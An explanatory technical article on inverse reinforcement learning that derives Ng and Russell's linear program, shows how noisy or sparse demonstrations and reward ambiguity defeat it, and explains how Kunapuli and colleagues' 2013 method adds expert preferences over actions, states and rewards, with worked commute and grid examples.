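# Adding expert preference advice to inverse reinforcement learning when demonstrations are few or noisy

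## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and why errors and gaps defeat it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine learning methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function scores each situation by how desirable it is, and IRL looks for scores under which the recorded choices make sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm works out how to collect as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. Economists had already been working on a closely related problem, the estimation of dynamic discrete choice models, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have ended up with very similar mathematics.

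Some tasks have an obvious reward. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, examples that Rawat and Rust take from earlier work, have no equally obvious formula, but many people can demonstrate them. The largest real-world application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers estimated a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

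Most people who teach a machine by example have a few recordings, some with mistakes in them, rather than 110 million trips. In *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013) proposed to make up for both shortcomings with preference advice. A domain expert says which states or actions are preferable and which to avoid, and the algorithm uses this advice together with the recordings. Their method extends Ng and Russell's, so this section starts with IRL without advice and where it fails.

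### A commute as a decision process

As an example, suppose a commuter drives to work each morning. At any moment she is in one of three situations, or states: at home, stuck in a traffic jam, or at work. At home she has two actions, taking the main road or taking the back street, and where each leads is partly random. From the jam she gets to work at the next step whatever she does, and once at work she stays there. The transition probabilities are as follows.

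| State | Action | Chance that the jam comes next | Chance that work comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Main road | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Home | Back street | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Jam | Either | 0 | 1 |
| Work | Either | 0 | 1 |

Each state also has a reward, which the commuter collects for every step she spends there. The rewards of home, jam and work are $r_H$, $r_J$ and $r_W$. A discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value. States, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and reward together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

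A policy is a rule, such as "always take the back street", that picks an action in every state or gives each action a probability there. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards when the commuter follows the policy. Work gives a reward of $r_W$ at every step forever, so its value is $r_W(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 10\,r_W$. The jam gives $r_J$ once and then leads to work, so its value is $r_J + 9\,r_W$. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward if the commuter takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards.

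Suppose the reward is 0 at home, −1 in the jam and 1 at work. Then the value of work is 10 and the value of the jam is 8. At home, the back street has a Q-value of $0.9 \times (0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 10) = 8.82$, and the main road has a Q-value of $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 10) = 8.1$. The back street's Q-value is higher by 0.72, so a commuter with these rewards who plans correctly takes it every morning.

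### From the record back to the reward

An IRL algorithm has a log of the commuter's mornings but not the three rewards. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) describes the data as a fixed list of states, actions and next states, and explains that the problem is inverse because the reward is missing. One recorded sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Besides trajectories, the classic methods need the transition probabilities, either known in advance or estimated from data, a discount factor, and an assumption about the person in the log, called the expert or the demonstrator. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally under the hidden reward.

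Behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions, is simpler than IRL. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, compares the two using routes through a city and recommends IRL because it generalises better. If the council closes the back street, a copied rule provides no alternative, whereas a planner that uses the commuter's reward can work out a new route. Whether that route suits the commuter depends on whether IRL has found the right reward.

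Ng and Russell's central result says exactly which rewards are compatible with a demonstrated policy. It takes a few lines of algebra. List the rewards of all $n$ states in a vector $r$. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $n \times n$ table whose row $i$ holds the probabilities of moving from state $i$ to every state when the agent takes $a$. Write $a^*$ for the demonstrated action, which may differ from state to state, and let $P_{a^*}$ be the table made up of the rows that belong to the demonstrated actions. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, a relation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

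$$v = r + \gamma P_{a^*} v .$$

Moving the second term to the left and solving for the values gives

$$v = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, because each row of $P_{a^*}$ sums to 1 and $\gamma$ is below 1. It also has a plain meaning. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand it as the series $I + \gamma P_{a^*} + \gamma^2 P_{a^*}^2 + \dots$, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of that sum is the expected number of future visits to state $j$ by someone who starts in state $i$, with later visits discounted.

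The Q-values of an action $a$ in all states are $r + \gamma P_a v$. The demonstrated policy is optimal if, in every state, the demonstrated action does at least as well as each alternative:

$$r + \gamma P_{a^*} v \;\ge\; r + \gamma P_a v .$$

The reward of the present state appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by $\gamma$ and substituting the expression for $v$ leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

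$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a \neq a^* .$$

The first bracket is the difference that the choice of action makes to the next state. The inverse turns that into a difference in all later visits, and multiplying by $r$ gives the resulting difference in reward. Checking one departure from the policy at a time is enough, even to rule out better plans that depart from it at several points. Policy iteration, a standard planning method that Rawat and Rust describe, repeatedly swaps in any action that beats the current one by this test, and when no swap helps, the policy is optimal.

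In the commute, with the back street as the demonstrated action, the row for home is 0 for home, −0.4 for the jam and +0.4 for work. Taking the back street therefore means 0.4 fewer expected steps in the jam and 0.4 more at work. The condition is $0.4\,(r_W - r_J) \ge 0$, which means that being at work is no worse than being in the jam. In the other two states both actions have the same effect, so any reward satisfies the condition.

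*Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016), a follow-up by two of the 2013 team, gives the condition without the exponent −1 and with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$. The missing exponent is an error, and the 2013 version is correct. The condition follows from the equation for the values, which includes the inverse on the same page of the 2016 paper. Without the inverse, multiplying the second bracket by $r$ would give each state's reward minus the discounted reward of the next state, instead of the sum of all future rewards that the argument requires.

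### Wrong actions, unvisited states and too many rewards

The condition assumes that every demonstrated action is right. Suppose the log holds only one morning, when the commuter was distracted and took the main road. The inequality then reverses to $r_J \ge r_W$, so every reward that satisfies it has her liking the jam at least as much as her desk. The calculation cannot reveal the mistake, because liking traffic jams is a consistent preference.

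Recording more mornings helps, up to a point. If she errs independently on 30 per cent of mornings and the learner relies on the action she takes most often, its chance of picking the wrong action is 30 per cent after one morning, about 22 per cent after three and about 8 per cent after eleven. Recordings that are both few and noisy are therefore worse than recordings that are only few or only noisy. Averaging works only for states that recur and errors that vary. Someone who wrongly believes the main road is quicker will take it every day, and a learner cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether she has odd goals or a false belief.

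Demonstrations can also miss some states entirely. $P_{a^*}$ needs a row for every state, including those the demonstrator never reached. Through the inverse, whatever the learner puts in a missing row changes the values of all the states from which that state is reachable. Odom and Natarajan write that noisy demonstrators and states that good policies rarely visit both undermine standard IRL. The second problem gets worse as the demonstrator gets more skilled, because a driver who avoids skids never shows how to get out of one.

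Small samples also make estimates of the transition probabilities less accurate when the learner has to estimate them. Komanduru and Honorio isolated this error by assuming that the demonstrator's action in every state is known. For a modified version of Ng and Russell's program, they prove that on the order of $n^2 \log(nk)/\beta^2$ samples are enough to find a reward under which the demonstrated policy is actually optimal. Here $n$ is the number of states, $k$ is the number of actions, and $\beta$ is the margin by which the demonstrated actions can outperform the alternatives under the reward that suits them best. Halving $\beta$ quadruples the number of samples. If the demonstrated policy can tie with another policy but never outperform it, no finite sample gives the guarantee.

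Even a complete and faultless record leaves a third problem, reward ambiguity. Setting $r$ to zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, as Komanduru and Honorio note, and makes every other policy optimal as well. Any reward that is the same in all states has the same effect. Researchers call such rewards degenerate, meaning that they fit the data but do not distinguish good behaviour from bad. The problem also affects newer methods. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) rule out the zero reward by requiring that all rewards add up to 1, but the uniform reward remains among their candidates. They warn that a solver may return such a reward, depending on the objective or on how it breaks ties.

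Among the rewards that do discriminate, many are equivalent for practical purposes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, lists the standard cases. One can multiply all rewards by a positive number, at least if the model's allowance for noise in people's choices changes to match. One can also add a constant to all rewards, as long as the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled; if the episode ends on arrival, a bonus for every step would favor taking longer to arrive. The remaining case, potential-based shaping, assigns any number $\psi(s)$ to each state, adds $\psi(s)$ to the reward for acting in $s$, and subtracts $\gamma$ times the expected $\psi$ of the next state. Along any route these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the $\psi$ of the starting state, which no action can change. A shaped reward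 usually depends on the action as well as the state, so a method limited to rewards that depend only on the state, like Ng and Russell's condition here, excludes most shaped rewards.

The remaining ambiguity can still do harm. In the commute example, $r_H$ does not appear in the condition. A reward of −1 for the jam and 0 elsewhere fits the back-street log, and so does a reward of 1 for work and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the commuter's employer now lets her stay at home. Under the first reward she stays, because setting out carries a small risk of the jam, but under the second she drives in as before. A thousand more mornings on the back street would not help to decide between the two rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this limit precisely for a common model in which people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. With the starting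 distribution and the transitions fixed, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and up to arbitrary changes in places where the expert never goes, which are the gaps in the record.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

An algorithm must return one reward out of this crowd. Ng and Russell turned the choice into a linear program (LP), that is, the maximisation of a linear objective under linear constraints, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. Kunapuli and colleagues use a slightly tidied version:

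$$\max_{r,\,\xi}\;\; -\lVert r \rVert_1 + \lambda_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i$$

subject to

$$(P^i_{a^*} - P^i_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r \ge \xi_i \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ and every action } a \neq a^*,$$

$$\xi_i \ge 0, \qquad |r_i| \le r_{\max} .$$

The superscript $i$ denotes the row for state $i$. Because the transition tables and the demonstrated actions are fixed, the expression in front of $r$ is a list of numbers, so the constraints are linear in the unknown rewards. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $n(m-1)$ comparisons.

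The variable $\xi_i$ is the gap in state $i$ between the demonstrated action and the next best one. It cannot exceed the result of any comparison in its state, and the objective maximises it, so it equals the smallest result. Strictly, it equals the difference in Q-values divided by $\gamma$, because the derivation dropped that factor. Requiring $\xi_i \ge 0$ restates Ng and Russell's condition. Maximising the sum of the gaps also favours rewards under which the demonstrator's choices are clearly right rather than barely right.

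The term $-\lVert r \rVert_1$ subtracts the absolute values of all the rewards. This penalty produces a sparse reward, with nonzero values only where they increase the weighted gaps by more than the penalty. The weight $\lambda_t$ sets how much the gaps count relative to sparsity, and its subscript stands for trajectories. (Ng and Russell put the weight on the sparsity term instead, which is equivalent if the weight is inverted.) The bound $r_{\max}$ keeps the objective from growing without limit. Doubling all the rewards doubles both the gaps and the penalty, so without the bound, scaling up any reward with a positive objective value would always increase the objective.

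In the commute example, only home has a choice that matters, and its gap is $0.4\,(r_W - r_J)$. Raising $r_W$ by one unit increases the sparsity penalty by 1 and the gap term by $0.4\,\lambda_t$; lowering $r_J$ by one unit does the same. If $\lambda_t$ is below 2.5, neither change improves the objective, and the solution is zero everywhere. If $\lambda_t$ is above 2.5, both rewards go to their bounds, and the program returns $-r_{\max}$ for the jam, $+r_{\max}$ for work and 0 for home. The zero for home comes from the sparsity term, not from any evidence in the log. Komanduru and Honorio make the same point in general terms, noting that Ng and Russell chose large gaps and sparse rewards to obtain a unique solution.

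The LP partly handles ambiguity but does nothing about errors. If it is given the morning on the main road, with the same $\lambda_t$, it returns $+r_{\max}$ for the jam and $-r_{\max}$ for work, with a gap as wide as before. Maximising the gap amplifies whatever is in the record, including errors. Because $r = 0$ satisfies all its constraints, the LP always has a solution and never signals that the demonstrations make no sense. When errors in different states contradict each other, the set of rewards that fit shrinks towards the degenerate ones, and a user who does not look at the output may miss this.

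### A demonstrator who chooses at random

Kunapuli and colleagues illustrate the extreme case on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent should get from the bottom left corner to the top right, moving north, east or north-east at each step. The demonstrator picks among these moves at random. They report that the program above can learn only $r = 0$ from these trajectories, and that an agent planning with this reward also wanders at random. Their intuition is that a random demonstrator does not distinguish one state from another. The result also has a short proof.

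Let there be $m$ actions, each chosen with probability $1/m$. The demonstrator's transition table is then the average of the tables for the single actions:

$$P_{a^*} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{a} P_a .$$

Add up the differences $P_{a^*} - P_a$ over all $m$ actions. The first term appears $m$ times and so contributes $m P_{a^*}$, which is the same as $\sum_a P_a$, and the second term takes away exactly that:

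$$\sum_{a} (P_{a^*} - P_a) = 0 .$$

Multiplying by $(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r$ keeps the sum at zero, so the $m$ comparisons in each state also add up to zero, whatever the reward. The constraints require each comparison to be at least $\xi_i$, which cannot be negative. Nonnegative numbers that sum to zero must all be zero, so $\xi_i = 0$ in every state. The second part of the objective therefore vanishes, leaving only $-\lVert r \rVert_1$ to maximise. Nonzero rewards under which all actions tie, such as a nonzero constant, still meet the constraints, but they make this term negative, while $r = 0$ makes it zero. The solution is therefore $r = 0$ for any value of $\lambda_t$.

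In the commute, a driver who tosses a coin at home to choose a road meets the jam with probability 0.3. This policy's expected reward minus that of the main road is $0.2\,(r_W - r_J)$. Its expected reward minus that of the back street is $-0.2\,(r_W - r_J)$. Both differences can be non-negative only if $r_W = r_J$.

The proof assumes that the linear program compares the demonstrator's behaviour with every action. As written, the program leaves out $a^*$, which makes sense when each state has one demonstrated action, but a demonstrator who tosses a coin has no such action. If the learner picks one anyway, the sum lacks a term and the proof fails. For example, if the learner treats the back street as $a^*$, only the comparison with the main road remains. A large enough $\lambda_t$ then produces a reward that favours work over the jam, solely because of the learner's choice of $a^*$.

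The probabilities need not be equal. If the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $w_a$, weighting each comparison by $w_a$ also makes the sum zero, so any mixture drives the gaps to zero as long as the program compares all the actions. This LP therefore cannot use a record in which the choices vary until somebody picks one action per state as the intended one, and that choice is doubtful when the demonstrations are noisy.

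The same arithmetic holds for a single state. Suppose the demonstrator never visited some state and the learner, having no evidence, fills that state's empty row with equal probabilities. If it then compares all the actions, the constraints force it to find a reward under which every action in that state is equally good, which is false for a state at the edge of a cliff.

### Demonstrator and adviser

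So far, one person has had to act well, act often and visit every state worth knowing about. Kunapuli and colleagues divide this work between two roles. The demonstrator produces the trajectories, which may contain mistakes. The adviser, whom they call the expert, states preferences about actions, the long-term values of states or their immediate rewards. Sometimes one teacher fills both roles. Odom and Natarajan make the same distinction and note that the demonstrator and the adviser may be different people.

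People often advise better than they act, because acting happens in real time. A distracted driver may make a wrong turn that she would never recommend, and when she isn't driving she can weigh factors she had no time to consider on the road. Kunapuli and colleagues base their case for advice mainly on this difference. They also cite research on sports coaching, where demonstration and instruction together teach motor skills better than either does alone.

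Advice can also cover states that a sensible demonstrator would avoid. An expert can tell the learner that ditches are bad without driving into one. She needs to know about driving, but she doesn't need to understand the linear program or assign numerical rewards. In Odom and Natarajan's example, an expert can tell the learner to come to a complete stop at all stop signs, whereas writing a reward function would require her to specify that a full stop at one particular sign is worth twice as much as a rolling one.

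Kunapuli and colleagues describe the adviser's advice as reasonably good and possibly noisy, and they drop only the older assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. In the commute example, a single remark that the back street is the better choice from home would contradict the absent-minded morning on the main road, and the program would have to weigh one against the other.

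## How stated preferences become constraints on the reward

A linear program accepts only linear inequalities, so someone must rewrite a remark such as "take the back street" as an inequality before it can influence the reward. Researchers had already found ways to do this for other kinds of learner. Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, one of the four people who developed the 2013 method, had worked on two of the earlier systems.

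### Rules for a classifier and for a football player

Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2002), in *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, added expert rules to a support vector machine, which separates two classes of points with a plane and tries to leave a wide gap on either side. One of their tasks was to predict whether breast cancer would return. Doctors had a rule that it returns if the tumour measures at least 4 cm and has spread to at least five lymph nodes. The rule covers a region of possible patients, and the plane must keep every point in that region on the "returns" side. This imposes infinitely many conditions, but a standard theorem about linear inequalities replaces them with a few linear constraints. Because rules can be wrong, the method also adds slack variables to the constraints, which measure how far the plane breaks a rule, and a weight in the objective that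 sets how heavily violations are penalized.

Applied directly, this rule and a companion rule for small tumours covered only 32 of 110 patients and classified 22 of them correctly. Used as constraints, without any patient data, the same rules produced a plane that classified 66.4 per cent of cases correctly. An ordinary support vector machine trained on all the data reached 66.2 per cent, and adding the data to the rules did not noticeably improve the result.

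Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, carried the idea over to a learner that acts. Two simulated footballers try to score against a goalkeeper, and the program estimates the Q-value of each thing the player with the ball can do. In an older version of the system, a coach who wanted more shooting near the goal had to write that the Q-value of shooting there is at least 1. Few coaches would know whether 1 is a high number. Maclin and his co-authors let the coach write instead that, within 15 metres of the goal and at a wide enough angle to the goalkeeper, the player should prefer shooting to passing. In the program this becomes

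$$Q_p(x) - Q_n(x) \ge \beta ,$$

where $p$ is the preferred action, $n$ is the other one, $x$ describes the situation, and $\beta$ is a minimum difference.

After 25,000 games, the player that learned with preferences earned more reward, averaged over ten runs, than the player given numerical advice and the player given none (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The coaches gave the two advised players similar but not identical advice, so the wording of the rules may explain some of the difference between them.

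In the football task, the programmers had fixed the reward in advance, at 2 for a goal and −1 for losing the ball or running out of time, and the Q-values were the unknowns. Kunapuli and colleagues kept the comparison between a preferred and an avoided option but treated the reward as the unknown.

### The general inequality

An adviser names a set of preferred options, Pref, and a set of options to avoid, Avoid. Both contain states or both contain actions, and no option should belong to both sets. Kunapuli and colleagues translate every such statement into the form

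$$\varphi(z; r) - \psi(z'; r) \ge \zeta + \delta \qquad \text{for all } z \in \text{Pref},\; z' \in \text{Avoid}.$$

The functions $\varphi$ and $\psi$ measure how good an option is when the reward is $r$. The three kinds of advice differ in whether these functions are the Q-value of an action, the long-term value of a state or the immediate reward of a state.

The advice margin $\zeta$ cannot be negative, and the program makes it as large as the rest of the objective allows. By contrast, the slack variables used by Fung and his co-authors measure a shortfall, so the program shrinks them. The adviser chooses the hardness $\delta$ separately for each piece of advice. At $\delta = 0$, the preferred option must be at least as good as the avoided one. A positive $\delta$ requires a minimum lead, and a negative one allows a small deficit.

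Any positive $\delta$ also rules out the degenerate rewards. If all states have the same reward, all states have the same value and all actions in a state have the same Q-value, so every difference on the left is zero, which is less than $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, the zero reward still satisfies every piece of advice, and only the objective can lead the program to a different reward. The drawback of a positive $\delta$ is that the adviser has to choose a number on the scale of the rewards, and preference advice is meant to spare her that sort of task.

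For the inequality to fit into a linear program, the left side must be linear in $r$. Immediate rewards obviously are. Long-term values are linear only if the policy is fixed, and Kunapuli and colleagues fix it to the demonstrator's. They write $B$ for the table of expected discounted visits,

$$B = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1},$$

so the state values are $v = Br$. If they had used the best policy for each candidate reward instead, every value would involve a maximum over policies, and a difference between two such maxima does not fit into a linear program.

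This convenience can distort the learned reward when the demonstrator performs poorly. Suppose an adviser recommends a mountain pass over a detour. A careful driver who takes the pass reaches a place worth 10, a careless one ends up in a ditch worth −10, and the detour leads safely to a place worth 5. The advice is right for a careful driver, who compares 10 with 5. But if the demonstrator drives into the ditch half the time, $B$ assigns the pass an average of 0, which is less than 5, so the true reward violates the constraint meant to express the advice. To satisfy the constraint, the program must overvalue the ditch or the far side of the pass, or undervalue the detour.

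This mismatch can be avoided if the expert's judgement and the algorithm's calculation are based on the same future after each action. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that does this by having the expert compare actions using samples of what a known policy does afterwards. In the 2013 method, the expert gives her opinion without seeing how the demonstrator would continue.

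### Preferences between actions

To give an action preference, the adviser picks a state $j$ and sorts some or all of the available actions into preferred and avoided ones. Odom and Natarajan give the example of a yellow traffic light, where an expert might prefer braking, advise against accelerating, and leave out turning the wheel because the driver may be about to turn right. The adviser does not specify which preferred action is best.

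The intended meaning is that the worst preferred action beats the best avoided one:

$$\min_{a \in \text{Pref}_j} q(j, a) \;-\; \max_{a' \in \text{Avoid}_j} q(j, a') \;\ge\; \zeta_j + \delta_j .$$

A minimum and a maximum are not linear. But the worst member of one group leads the best member of another by some amount exactly when every member of the first group leads every member of the second by that amount. One inequality per pair therefore has the same meaning, and each of these is linear:

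$$(P^j_a - P^j_{a'})\, B\, r \;\ge\; \zeta_j + \delta_j \qquad \text{for every } a \in \text{Pref}_j,\; a' \in \text{Avoid}_j .$$

This constraint has the same form as Ng and Russell's condition, with a preferred action in place of the demonstrated one. Like the gaps $\xi_i$, the numbers $\zeta_j$ and $\delta_j$ are differences in Q-values divided by $\gamma$.

In the commute, "from home, take the back street rather than the main road" becomes the constraint $0.4\,(r_W - r_J) \ge \zeta + \delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, the reward for being at work must exceed the reward for sitting in the jam by at least 0.5. The result is the same whether the log contains the normal mornings or only the distracted one, because the commuter never returns home within an episode, so her choice there cannot affect what happens after she has left.

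If $S_e$ is the set of states about which the adviser has an opinion, the complete program is

$$\max_{r,\,\xi,\,\zeta}\;\; -\lVert r \rVert_1 + \lambda_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i + \lambda_a \sum_{j \in S_e} \zeta_j$$

subject to

$$(P^i_{a^*} - P^i_a)\, B\, r \ge \xi_i \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ and every action } a \neq a^*,$$

$$(P^j_a - P^j_{a'})\, B\, r \ge \zeta_j + \delta_j \quad \text{for every } a \in \text{Pref}_j,\; a' \in \text{Avoid}_j,\; j \in S_e,$$

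$$\zeta_j \ge 0, \qquad |r_i| \le r_{\max} .$$

The new weight $\lambda_a$ sets how much the advice counts. The requirement $\xi_i \ge 0$ is dropped so that a solution can still exist when the adviser contradicts the log. The absolute values in $\lVert r \rVert_1$ are not linear either, but a method that Fung and colleagues spell out replaces them with linear terms. It adds a variable $t_i$ for each state, requires $-t_i \le r_i \le t_i$, and subtracts the sum of the $t_i$ in the objective. At the optimum, each $t_i$ equals $|r_i|$.

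### Preferences between states

A state preference compares situations. The adviser might want a robot to stay out of a marsh, for instance, without having a view on how it should steer. For the $j$-th piece of advice she names two sets of states, and the worst preferred state must have a higher long-term value than the best avoided one. The value of state $s$ is $B_s r$, where $B_s$ is the row of $B$ for that state, so the constraints are

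$$(B_s - B_{s'})\, r \;\ge\; \zeta_j + \delta_j \qquad \text{for every } s \in \text{Pref}_j,\; s' \in \text{Avoid}_j .$$

With $T$ pieces of advice and a weight $\lambda_s$, the program becomes

$$\max_{r,\,\xi,\,\zeta}\;\; -\lVert r \rVert_1 + \lambda_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i + \lambda_s \sum_{j=1}^{T} \zeta_j$$

subject to

$$(P^i_{a^*} - P^i_a)\, B\, r \ge \xi_i \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ and every action } a \neq a^*,$$

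$$(B_s - B_{s'})\, r \ge \zeta_j + \delta_j \quad \text{for every } s \in \text{Pref}_j,\; s' \in \text{Avoid}_j,\; j = 1, \dots, T,$$

$$\zeta_j \ge 0, \qquad |r_i| \le r_{\max} .$$

For a commuter who takes the back street, the row of $B$ for home is 1 for home, 0.09 for the jam and 8.91 for work. The row for the jam is 0, 1 and 9. If the adviser would rather see the commuter at home than in the jam, the constraint is therefore

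$$r_H - 0.91\,r_J - 0.09\,r_W \;\ge\; \zeta + \delta .$$

The new constraint includes the reward for home, $r_H$, which appears in neither the constraints from the log nor the action preference. State preferences can therefore help with ambiguity as well as errors. The back-street log is consistent with both a reward of −1 for the jam alone and a reward of 1 for work alone, but one answer from the adviser can distinguish them. The left side of the new constraint is 0.91 under the first reward and −0.09 under the second. It is negative under the second because someone in the jam is sure to be at work at the next step and someone at home is not.

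### Preferences between immediate rewards

The third kind of advice orders the rewards themselves. Its constraints are

$$r(s) - r(s') \;\ge\; \zeta_j + \delta_j \qquad \text{for every } s \in \text{Pref}_j,\; s' \in \text{Avoid}_j .$$

These inequalities replace the state-preference inequalities on $B_s - B_{s'}$, and the weight $\lambda_r$ replaces $\lambda_s$. The rest of the program is unchanged. Because the new inequalities do not contain $B$, an erratic demonstrator cannot change what a reward preference means.

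Rewards and values can rank two states in opposite orders. Suppose home has a reward of 0, the jam −1 and work 20. Home's reward is 1 higher than the jam's, but its value as a starting point is 0.89 lower, because the jam leads straight to work. An adviser who says that home is better than the jam could mean either reward or value, and whoever enters her remark into the program has to know which.

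### How the number of constraints grows

Each pair of a preferred and an avoided option adds one inequality, so advice with 3 preferred and 5 avoided options adds 15 constraints. This seldom matters for advice about actions, because most of the tasks have only three or four actions, but sets of states can be much larger.

The problem arose in a simulated traffic task in which a program controls the lights at two junctions. The task has 256 states, which matches two junctions with four approaches each, where every approach has either light or heavy traffic. The adviser preferred states in which only one approach to each junction is busy. Read literally, this describes 4 × 4 = 16 states, and comparing each of them with the other 240 takes 3,840 constraints. The demonstrations need the same number, because there are 16 actions and so each of the 256 states has 15 alternatives to the demonstrated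 one. This single preference would therefore double the number of constraints.

Kunapuli and colleagues dealt with this by drawing a uniform random sample of the avoided states and writing constraints only for those. They argue that sampling fits their aim of giving small amounts of accurate advice. But no constraint keeps the value of an unsampled avoided state below the values of the preferred states, so the program enforces only part of the advice. They also point out that their count of advice doesn't show how large state advice is, because it treats a pair of sets as one piece however many states the sets contain. By that count, the traffic task used 45 pieces of action advice and only 2 of state advice.

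The sampling was avoidable. For each piece of advice, one can add a single unknown threshold $\tau_j$ and require

$$B_s r \ge \tau_j + \zeta_j + \delta_j \;\;\text{for every } s \in \text{Pref}_j, \qquad B_{s'} r \le \tau_j \;\;\text{for every } s' \in \text{Avoid}_j .$$

If these constraints hold, every preferred state's value exceeds every avoided state's value by at least $\zeta_j + \delta_j$. Conversely, if every pair satisfies the original inequality, setting $\tau_j$ to the highest value among the avoided states satisfies the new constraints. The two versions therefore allow the same rewards, but the threshold version has only one constraint for each preferred or avoided state. In the traffic example, this reduces the number of constraints from 3,840 to 256 without leaving out any avoided states.

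### Nine remarks on a grid

The 10 × 10 grid with the random demonstrator shows what the three kinds of advice do when the log alone yields only a reward of zero. The quickest route from the bottom left corner to the top right is nine north-east moves.

Adding advice does not make the log any more informative. The comparisons in each state still sum to zero, so the smallest is at most zero. Now that $\xi_i$ may be negative, any reward that separates the actions makes it negative and lowers the objective. Fitting the log therefore favours rewards that leave the actions tied, and any distinction between squares has to come from the adviser.

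For the action preferences, the expert advises the agent to prefer north-east to north and east on each of the nine diagonal squares before the goal. These nine pieces of advice, on a grid of 100 squares, give 18 constraints, with the hardness set to zero. The program returned what Kunapuli and colleagues call a reasonable reward function, which reflects the advice despite the random trajectories. If each move lands on the square it points to, $P_a B r$ is the value of that square, so preferring north-east means that the next square on the diagonal has a higher value than the squares to the north and east.

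The state preferences also number nine. For each diagonal square before the goal, the adviser prefers that square to the one above it and the one to its right, again with a hardness of zero. These preferences compare the agent's current square with its neighbours, but the agent decides where to go by comparing the possible next squares with each other. The preferences therefore do not quite guarantee what Kunapuli and colleagues say they ensure, that an agent on the diagonal finds the next diagonal square more appealing than those around it. For example, if the start has a reward of 10, the square above it has a reward of 1, and all others have 0, then all nine preferences hold, some as ties, yet an agent at the start should go north.

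In practice the objective steers the program away from such solutions, because a reward on the square above the start reduces the advice margin there. The program returned a reward that distinguished between squares more sharply than the reward from action preferences did, probably because a square's own reward counts in full towards its value but cancels out when its actions are compared. The program can therefore widen the margins directly by placing reward on the diagonal squares.

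For the reward preferences, the adviser ranks the ten diagonal squares, including the goal, so that the immediate reward never falls on the way from start to goal. This time the advice is hard, with $\delta = 0.15\,r_{\max}$ between each square and the next. The nine margins add up to the reward of the goal, minus the reward of the start, minus $9\delta$. The rewards in between cancel, so the program can increase the total only by raising the goal's reward or lowering the start's. It takes both to their limits, and the reported solution has $-r_{\max}$ at the start and $+r_{\max}$ at the goal.

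Kunapuli and colleagues describe the rewards between the two ends as rising by $\delta$ from square to square. Nine such steps cover only $1.35\,r_{\max}$ of the $2\,r_{\max}$ range, so at least one step must be larger. The same arithmetic explains why they warn that $r_{\max}$ must be set carefully. If $\delta$ exceeds two ninths of $r_{\max}$ (about $0.22\,r_{\max}$), the rewards for the ten squares cannot all fit between the bounds, and the program has no solution.

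The learned reward follows the adviser's ranking closely, but an agent that plans with it performs worse than it could. The first squares of the diagonal have negative rewards, while the penalty on nonzero rewards tends to keep squares that nobody mentioned near zero. An agent at the start therefore gains by leaving the diagonal. It can go north, follow a parallel line north-east, and step east back onto the diagonal where the rewards are positive, which takes ten moves instead of nine.

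The adviser correctly ranked squares closer to the goal as better, but did not compare the diagonal with the rest of the grid. An agent needs that comparison to decide whether to stay on the diagonal. Kunapuli and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards would produce better behaviour, and that they could have ranked the diagonal above its neighbours. They left the advice as it was to show that the program can accurately reproduce a ranking of rewards.

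### What the adviser has to know

Each kind of advice requires different knowledge. An action preference suits an adviser who knows the right move in a particular situation. Kunapuli and colleagues give the example of a red light in the United States, where a driver may turn right but not left. This advice concerns the turn itself and would be awkward to state as a preference between states, because there is nothing wrong with being at a red light, and the place to the left may be as good as the one to the right.

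They recommend state preferences for terrain with dangerous or unexplored regions. An adviser can circle a marsh on the map and rank it below dry land in a single statement. With action preferences, she would have to mark which moves lead into the marsh from each square along its edge, and also give advice for the squares inside it in case the agent ends up there.

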